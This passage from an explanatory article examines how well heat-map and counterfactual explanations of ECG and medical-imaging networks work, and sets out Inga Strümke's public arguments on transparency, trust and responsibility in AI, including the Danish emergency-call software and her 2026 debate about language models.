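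In one experiment, the researchers took the 1% of the input that a method ranked highest, replaced it with values interpolated from neighbouring points plus some noise, and ran the network again. They repeated this until they had altered 30% of the input. If a method had found what the network relies on, performance should have fallen sharply. In another experiment, they replaced the learned weights of one network with random numbers, layer by layer. A map that depends on what the network has learned should then no longer resemble the original. The table gives the results for five of the methods.

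| Attribution method | Area under the curve after disturbing the top 30% | Resemblance after randomising all weights |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | about 0.50 | some left |
| Saliency | about 0.65 | some left |
| Gradient × Input | about 0.65 | almost none |
| DeepLiftSHAP | about 0.65 | almost none |
| Grad-CAM | 0.92 | almost none |

Saliency scores each voltage by how much the output changes when that voltage changes slightly, and SmoothGrad averages these scores over several noisy copies of the ECG. Gradient × Input multiplies the output's sensitivity to each voltage by the voltage itself, and DeepLiftSHAP compares the ECG with reference ECGs. Most of the other methods ended near 0.75 in the first experiment.

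Grad-CAM performed poorly. In a network that reads all leads together, it normally gives every lead the same score at a given moment, so 30% of the input would be about 0.36 seconds of a 1.2-second beat, enough to cover the QRS complex and much of the T wave. Yet the networks still performed well without the parts Grad-CAM ranked highest. It passed the randomised-weights test, but this shows only that its maps depend on the network, not that they highlight the right parts of the ECG. SmoothGrad's advantage may be somewhat exaggerated. If its top points were scattered over the trace, disturbing them would have spread noise everywhere, and part of the collapse in performance could be a reaction to unnatural ECGs, as with the wave blanking of 2021.

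These results give less reason to hope that median beats would solve the problem Storås and her coauthors met in 2023. Every network in the Utrecht study used median beats, and Grad-CAM still identified the important parts poorly. Median beats might make the maps easier for doctors to read, which the Utrecht group didn't test, but that wouldn't help if the maps highlighted the wrong region.

The Utrecht study did not test the 2021 maps. Hicks and colleagues used ECGradCAM instead of the standard Grad-CAM, on networks with much longer filters. None of the Utrecht networks predicted sex or measured intervals. Four of the nine diagnoses also concern rhythm or heart rate, which a single beat shows only indirectly, so those networks may have used faint cues that are hard for any method to locate.

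By contrast, in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods for Electrocardiogram* (2022), Grad-CAM did best of 11 methods on three measures adapted to ECGs. The study covered only premature beats, which stand out from their neighbours. A coarse map can probably mark a whole abnormal beat well enough but not separate the slope of an R wave from its peak.

Other methods have their own biases. In *Beyond Local Inspection*, Gumpfer, Guckert and colleagues (2026) compared the scores from 13 methods, not including Grad-CAM, with the parts of the ECG that doctors should examine under clinical guidelines. Several methods' scores mainly followed the height of the signal. For poor blood supply to the heart, the relevant part is the ST segment, which is normally almost flat. One method gave it 4.6% of the total score, while a variant that uses only the sign of each voltage gave it 63.8% on the same network.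 Random scores would have given it 38%.

The guidelines show what doctors look at, but a network may have learned something else. If it recognised poor blood supply from the R wave, an accurate map would score badly in this comparison. Gumpfer and colleagues accept this and say they tested whether the maps were plausible, not whether they were faithful to the model. But the gap between 4.6% and 63.8% is a problem whatever the network had learned, because a doctor shown only one of the two maps could not know that the other exists.

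### Auditing and discovery across many patients

The strongest argument for attribution methods is their usefulness to developers and researchers, more than to doctors at the bedside. In *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis*, Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) use maps to audit networks before deployment and to look for patterns in the data. They say only studies with cardiologists can settle whether a single map helps a doctor.

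They first tested four methods on a task with a known answer. They trained two types of network to predict the heights of the P, R and T waves in each lead, and checked whether the maps highlighted the right wave and lead. Only saliency put the most weight around the right wave in all six cases. The other methods, including Grad-CAM, tended to favour the R peak even when the network was measuring another wave. Such a bias could help explain why maps for sex prediction highlight the QRS complex. It can't fully explain the 2021 result, because those maps did mark the T wave when the network measured its height, and the wave blanking also pointed to the QRS complex.

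Wagner and colleagues then aligned the saliency maps by heartbeat and averaged them over the 100 ECGs with the strongest output for each diagnosis, which removes much of the random variation in single maps. For old heart attacks in the heart's front wall, the networks relied most on the start of the QRS complex in leads V1 and V2, where cardiologists also look. An average map still can't show whether a high or a low voltage mattered, so the researchers also tested the networks for named concepts, such as a wide QRS complex, and found that they used the expected ones.

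To look for new patterns, the researchers grouped ECGs by their heat maps. The groups matched two known types of heart attack better than groups based on the ECGs themselves or on the network's internal features. Within a single type of heart attack, the method found subgroups that reflected the criteria used to label the data. It can therefore recover real structure, but here the structure was already known. In Storås's thesis work on dry eye disease, explanations ranked tear proteins by their influence on a model's predictions. The top proteins included several known markers of the disease and others that nobody had yet studied in connection with it. Laboratory work is needed to test whether those others are involved in the disease.

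Saliency isn't a safe choice either. When the researchers in Utrecht randomised all the model's weights, saliency was one of the methods whose maps still bore some resemblance to the originals. An auditor would do better to treat a map as a hint and test it by changing the input.

*Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), a study without Strümke, tested explanations of a network that detects disease in bowel images. One method draws a separate heat map for each concept the network has learned. Its maps suggested that the network used medical instruments as a sign of a healthy bowel, though another method had rated instruments as unimportant. When the researchers pasted instruments into other images, accuracy on abnormal ones fell from 94.3% to 78.3%, while accuracy on normal ones rose slightly.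 The five gastroenterologists who reviewed the explanations disagreed about which they wanted, and one wanted none during procedures. The researchers concluded that the explanations were not ready for the clinic but were useful to developers, and the instrument example supports their conclusion.

### Counterfactual ECGs

A counterfactual explanation instead shows what would have to change in an ECG for the network to give another output. A generative model trained to produce realistic ECGs alters the original so that the network's output shifts, and the doctor compares the two versions. Arends and colleagues cite recent work of this kind, including a 2025 framework by Jang and colleagues, and report that such methods have begun to produce changes that doctors recognise, such as a different T-wave shape or PR interval.

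A counterfactual is more specific than a heat map. A T wave marked red on a heat map could mean that its height, its shape or the QT interval mattered, whereas a counterfactual would show the T wave becoming flatter or ending later. Arends and colleagues rank explanations from 0 (no explanation) to 5 (reasoning like an expert's). Heat maps are at level 1 because they only give a location. Counterfactuals could reach level 2, where explanations show how changes to the ECG affect the output, or level 3, where they name the feature in clinical terms.

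Counterfactuals would suit the question left open in 2021 of whether the downslope of the R wave matters by itself. But the answer would depend on the generative model, which may change slope and height together if steep slopes and tall R waves usually occur together in its training data. The counterfactuals then couldn't separate the two explanations. They also describe the network rather than the heart, so a change that switches the prediction from "female" to "male" needn't correspond to any biological cause. Arends and his coauthors recommend the approach but didn't test it.

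Doctors may not welcome counterfactuals at first. In *Explainable AI (XAI) for Arrhythmia detection from electrocardiograms* (2025), medical professionals preferred heat maps to counterfactuals because heat maps corresponded more clearly to how they read ECGs. As in the polyp survey, this preference doesn't show which kind of explanation would help them notice that a network was wrong.

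## Strümke's public case for transparent AI in healthcare

Strümke has argued in newspapers, interviews and a bestselling book that people should understand AI and know who is responsible for it. She has mostly discussed AI in general. She addresses healthcare in most detail in a 2022 paper, written with 13 coauthors, about software that listens to emergency calls. That paper is more cautious about explanations than the 2021 ECG paper, which called high-risk black-box decisions irresponsible.

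### Newspaper articles from the Simula years

In 2020 Strümke coauthored two opinion pieces on algorithms that discriminate, according to NTNU's publication list. One of her coauthors was Michael Riegler, who helped conceive the 2021 ECG study. In 2021 she and Ishita Barua, a physician whose doctorate dealt with AI for finding polyps in the bowel, argued in the newspaper Aftenposten that AI developers need a professional ethic, as doctors have. That article was about medicine as a model for AI developers, not about how hospitals should use AI. In a second article, in 2022, the two asked how to keep algorithms under control and offered researchers' help.

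### The Danish cardiac-arrest software

*To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines software that Copenhagen's emergency line uses to recognise cardiac arrest. Strümke is the twelfth of the paper's 14 authors, and SimulaMet's Department of Holistic Systems is among the affiliations. Two other authors had initiated the software. Dispatchers recognise about 75% of cases without it. A neural network analyses the conversation and alerts the dispatcher if it detects a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher then asks again whether the patient is conscious and breathing, and decides whether to tell the caller to start chest compressions. Survival is unlikely after 15 minutes without compressions.

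In a retrospective study, the software found more cases than the dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more cases than those without them, because they rarely acted on the alerts adequately. Amann and colleagues suspect that the dispatchers lacked trust in the software, which raised many false alarms and didn't indicate which words had triggered an alert or how certain it was.

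False alarms are hard to avoid because cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls. Suppose 100 of 10,000 calls concern a cardiac arrest, and the software catches 85 of them but also flags 2% of the other calls, which produces 198 false alarms. About 70% of its alerts are then wrong, so a dispatcher could reasonably ignore most of them.

The group compared two options. If the software stays opaque, only excellent results in clinical trials can justify its use, and the developers must make sure it works for every dialect and accent in Denmark. If it gives explanations, it could highlight the words that most influenced the alert, and the dispatcher could judge whether those words matter. The developers would then have to validate the explanations too.

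Amann and colleagues also argue that this choice determines what kind of tool the software is. A dispatcher who disagrees with an unexplained alert can only obey or ignore it. They therefore doubt that the software supports the dispatcher's decision at all, and add that patients might even do better if dispatchers had no say. A doctor whose network flags heart disease on a normal-looking ECG is in a similar position, but usually has more time to order another test.

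The paper concludes that whether medical AI needs explanations can't be settled in general and has to be assessed for each system. It warns against "any absolute dos or don'ts", including laws that would make explainability compulsory. This is the closest Strümke comes to answering two well-known objections to explaining black boxes in medicine, although she wrote it with co-authors and the wording may not be hers.

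Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) raised one of these objections in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, arguing that current methods can't give reliable explanations for individual patients and that thorough validation is a better safeguard. Amann and colleagues also cite experimental evidence that people can be worse at noticing a model's errors when they see how it works, possibly because they have too much information to process.

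The group answers that if sound, well-validated and easily grasped explanations were available, there would be "no valid argument against their inclusion". It adds that explanations are no excuse for skipping clinical validation. This answer concedes most of the objection, since the dispute is about whether such explanations exist. For ECGs, the tests of heat maps give little reason to think they do.

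The Danish trial exposes a weakness in relying on accuracy alone, because an accurate tool is useless if staff ignore it. A trial can also show that an opaque tool helps only if staff follow it before the trial has given them a reason to. But the paper reports no test of whether highlighted words would have changed the dispatchers' behaviour, and fewer false alarms might have done more to change it.

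In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, Rudin (2019) objects to explaining black boxes because an explanation added afterwards only approximates the model and misleads wherever the two differ. Rudin wants high-stakes decisions to use models that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules. Amann and colleagues acknowledge that inaccurate explanations are dangerous, but reply that even a regression or a decision tree is readable only if it is simple enough and has suitable inputs. They also oppose banning types of algorithm in advance.

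For ECGs, Rudin's proposal may reduce accuracy. A doctor can read a model that uses the QRS duration and a few wave heights, but not one that uses 60,000 voltages. In the 2021 study, the simple model for predicting sex was 16 percentage points less accurate than the network. That figure is only a rough guide to the loss, because a better set of measurements might have narrowed the gap. The loss could be small for a diagnosis that doctors already make from a few measurements, which would make Rudin's argument hard to reject.

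### The book and the limits of explanation

Strümke's book *Maskiner som tenker* ("Machines That Think") came out in April 2023. In her preface to the German edition, which opens with a foreword by an AI executive at IBM (Dalen, *Geleitwort*, 2024), she writes that a publisher approached her in June 2022 about a book for a niche audience. When ChatGPT appeared that November, she persuaded the publisher to release the book half a year earlier than planned. It sold about 60,000 copies in 2023, and every member of the Norwegian parliament received one. She writes that AI will develop according to European values only if an informed public takes part in the debate. In an interview about the English edition, ASUG's *The Computational History and Foundation Behind Today's AI*, she said she wrote for everyone because "AI affects all of society".

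Healthcare isn't the main subject of Strümke's book. In *Superkrefter til glede og besvær*, a review of her book and one by Barua for a Norwegian medical journal, the surgeon Erik Fosse (2024) writes that Strümke's interest is AI itself, while Barua's book centres on patients and the health service. Strümke contributed to Barua's book, *Kunstig intelligens redder liv* ("Artificial intelligence saves lives"). In the foreword, Barua (2023) calls Strümke the foremost AI expert she knew of, but doesn't say which parts Strümke worked on. One chapter title, "The social dilemma for AI developers", closely matches the title of a paper Strümke published in 2021. The book also has a chapter called "Black box", but there is no good basis for attributing its views to Strümke.

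In her own book, Strümke is sceptical about explaining machine learning models. In a passage reprinted in *Intelligence explained*, a 2024 interview for the journal of the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, the offshore safety regulator, she calls it an open question what a possible and adequate explanation of such a model would be. She thinks it is impossible to explain something complicated in simple terms, and compares the attempt to drawing a cube as a square, which loses a dimension. Every explanation leaves something out, so somebody has to decide what to omit.

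The passage is about AI in general, but it describes the ECG heat maps well. Researchers chose to drop negative values in Grad-CAM and to average over the leads in ECGradCAM, and a doctor can't see either choice in the finished map. The passage also weakens the argument that doctors should accept a network because it comes with an explanation. Doctors would need to know what the explanation omits, and perhaps see a second one that omits something else.

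### Trust in people and reliance on machines

In the same interview, Strümke gave three reasons why AI should be explainable:

- People can't protect their own interests if they don't understand what is going on.
- Models may have found answers that humans can't come up with, and explanations could turn these into new knowledge.
- Organisations have to comply with the law, including the EU's data protection regulation, its AI Act and the Norwegian Public Administration Act.

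None of the three is specific to health. The second is close to the aim of "knowledge discovery" in the 2021 ECG study. The third fits awkwardly with the 2022 paper's warning against making explainability a legal requirement, although one can oppose a rule in general and still want organisations to obey existing laws. Dalen recalls that when the European Parliament passed the AI Act in March 2024, Strümke texted him that she was happy. The EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

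When the interviewer asked how people can trust decisions by a technology they don't fully understand, Strümke rejected the question because she considers it meaningless to talk about trusting a mechanical process. She said trust is "something you have in players", evidently meaning people and organisations, which can make promises and answer for their actions. She said people don't yet regard machines as players, and compared the question to asking whether we should have confidence in a quadratic equation.

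In the prologue to her book, Strümke describes how a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Arizona. In Strümke's account, the computer had detected Herzberg but classified her as something it didn't need to stop for. Prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide and did not hold Uber responsible. Strümke objects that saying "the computer made a mistake" hides who was responsible, because a computer only produces numbers, and engineers had decided which number would make the car brake.

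This argument applies fairly directly to hospitals, though she doesn't apply it to them herself. Suppose a hospital buys a network that gives each ECG a score between 0 and 1 for hidden heart disease and alerts the doctor above 0.7. Somebody chose that threshold, and lowering it to 0.5 would mean missing fewer patients but sending more healthy people for further tests. On her account, the hospital can trust only the people and institutions behind the network. It would need to know who set the threshold, whose ECGs the vendor used for training, who checks the results after a software update, and who is liable for a missed diagnosis. Without clear answers, the doctor could, like the safety driver, take the blame for a system that other people designed.

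Most of these questions can be answered without looking inside the network. Her account of trust therefore supports openness about data, testing and responsibility more strongly than it supports heat maps.

The comparison with a quadratic equation goes too far, though. Anyone can check a solution to the equation by putting it back in, but a doctor often can't check a network's output. Reliance on a machine can also be well or badly founded, depending on how the machine has performed in tests, and people who ask whether they can trust it usually want to know which. Strümke's 2022 paper with Amann and others uses "trust" in that sense throughout. The two physicians who lost confidence in an ECG network after seeing its heat maps were also judging how far to rely on it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "trust" means, but her point about responsibility stands.

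### Language models and the 2026 prize

By 2025 Strümke often discussed language models, and one of her Aftenposten articles that year was titled, in rough translation, "Why language models drive me up the wall". In August 2026 she debated their reliability with John Markus Lervik, founder of the software company Cognite, at Arendalsuka, Norway's annual political festival. Strümke argued that a system built on a language model remains probabilistic, so the same question can produce different answers. Lervik replied that companies can remove this uncertainty by using the model only to coordinate the work and taking the answers from their own controlled data.

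Lasse Ruud, who followed the debate, accused Strümke of exaggerating. He is chief executive of the AI company PowerAI and has a commercial interest in businesses adopting the technology. Ruud (2026) argues in *Strümke har rett om språkmodellen, men overdriver* ("Strümke is right about the language model, but exaggerates") that she describes the model, while Lervik describes the system around it, which is what businesses use. In his example, an employee asks how much a customer owes. The model interprets the question and starts a lookup in the accounts, which return 143,762 kroner. The amount should stay the same even if the wording of the answer varies.

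The example is sound, and a hospital could retrieve a patient's latest potassium level in the same way, because the answer is already in a database. But a lookup can't determine whether that level is dangerous for this patient, which is a matter of judgement. Ruud also admits that the search can find the wrong document and that the model can misinterpret the right one, which is close to what Strümke said. He further accuses her of encouraging an unnecessary fear of using AI, but the words he quotes from her don't support this. A month earlier, the headline of Trong-Johansen's Digi.no interview with her, *KI-agentene er langt bedre enn de fleste masterstudentene* (2026), had quoted her as saying that AI agents are far better than most master's students.

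The dispute has little bearing on the ECG networks. Once trained, such a network normally gives the same output every time it receives the same ECG, but doctors can't tell why it gave that output.

In October 2026 Strümke received the Akademikerprisen, a prize of 200,000 kroner from Akademikerne, a federation of unions for graduates. The jury praised her for moving the debate from industry hype and public fear towards critical understanding (Rognsvåg, 2026, *KI-forsker Inga Strümke får Akademikerprisen*). Strümke told the press that most frontier AI research happens behind closed doors, and that independent researchers must provide knowledge "not controlled by those who profit from the technology". She was speaking of AI in general, but the point also applies to medical software. For example, the model behind the Danish emergency software is proprietary, which limits how outsiders can explain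 or test it.

In her acceptance speech, published by Akademikerne, she said that the system the technology operates in is frightening, not the technology itself. She also asked whether knowledge is valuable because people can use it or just because they have it. A correct warning is valuable to a patient with an undetected heart condition even if nobody understands it. Her wish to learn from machines is therefore a separate reason to want explanations, and a stronger one in research than in an emergency ward.

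### Whether the Simula research shaped her views

Strümke's public arguments have some connections to her research at Simula. Riegler worked with her on both ECG research and newspaper articles. The idea that explanations can reveal new knowledge appears in both the 2021 study and the 2024 interview. Her warning that somebody must decide what an explanation leaves out resembles the argument in her Shapley papers that a score's meaning depends on which payoff the researcher chooses to divide.

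But she doesn't draw these connections herself. In the 2024 interview, the preface to her book and her remarks to the press about the prize, she doesn't mention ECGs, medical models or Simula. Her example in the prologue is a car. She had also worked on the responsible use of AI at PwC before she joined Simula, so some of these concerns may be older than her medical research. Her views and the research overlap in theme and timing, but her statements give no evidence that the research caused the views.
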